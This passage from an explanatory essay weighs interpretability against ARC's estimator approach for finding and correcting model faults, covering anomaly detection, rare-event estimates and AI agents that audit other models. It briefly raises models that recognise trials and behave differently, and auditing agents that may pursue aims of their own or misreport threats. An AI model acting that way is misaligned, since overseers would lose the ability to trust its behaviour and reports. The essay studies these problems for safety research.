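A commenter argued that no account of a model's weights can show whether following an instruction literally is helpful or negligent, because that depends on facts outside the model. The objection is strong for broad aims, such as serving a user's intentions, but weaker for narrow rules, such as never opening certain files. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is the question of what to align a model to.

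People also have to supply correct answers or a trustworthy source of them. Christiano's method needs situations in which the diamond is almost always safe, and latent adversarial training needs the right output for every input. Another model can supply the answers, as in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, but people then have to check them.

The case for doing without human understanding is strongest for faults that nobody has anticipated, because people can't write tests for them. But an anomaly detector can also flag outputs that are unusual without being faulty. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, 10 of them faulty, and the detector flags all 10 along with 0.1 percent of the rest. Only about 1 percent of the flagged outputs are faulty. The developer can reject everything flagged and lose any new solutions among them, or find out why the model produced each one, which again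 requires an explanation that a person can judge.

People can sometimes justify a correction to others without explaining how it works. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they help, even though nobody knows how they work. A trial is weaker evidence about a model that can recognise the trial and behave differently. ARC's estimates are meant to cover such cases, but nobody could confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling. Regulators could check the estimator on more common events, but would then have to decide whether to trust it on rare ones.

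People also have reasons to understand a model besides correcting its faults. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that people could learn from the reasoning behind discoveries such as move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and could learn from discoveries in medicine and science in the same way. An explanation that only an algorithm can use would not teach people this reasoning, even if it corrected the model well.

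### Leaving the interpretation to another AI

AI systems already do some of the interpreting, as the Claude agent did in Anthropic's auditing game. A person who relies on an agent's report needs to understand less about the model, but needs good evidence that the agent is reliable. Tests on planted faults provide some evidence, although the agent may not detect natural faults at the same rate.

The agent might also be unreliable in the same way as the model it examines, especially if one company trained both by similar methods. Christiano worries that people may become unable to tell whether AI assistants are reporting real threats or false alarms. A second AI reader would help only if people had reason to think it would make different mistakes, and finding such a reason takes some understanding of how both systems work.

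ARC's estimator would have the advantage of following a fixed procedure that people could study, whereas an AI agent might have aims of its own. But the estimator would have to accept parts of the explanation on trust. Suppose a training program tries a huge number of possible weights and keeps a set that behaves strangely by luck. An algorithm that tracked the search could record this but could not give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the record without verifying it.

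Neyman finds this acceptable because a successful theory would guarantee the accuracy of the explaining algorithm and the estimator together. People would then need to understand one method and the argument for it, instead of the contents of every new model. However, the guarantee would hold on average over the randomness of training, so the estimate for the model a company releases could still be badly wrong.
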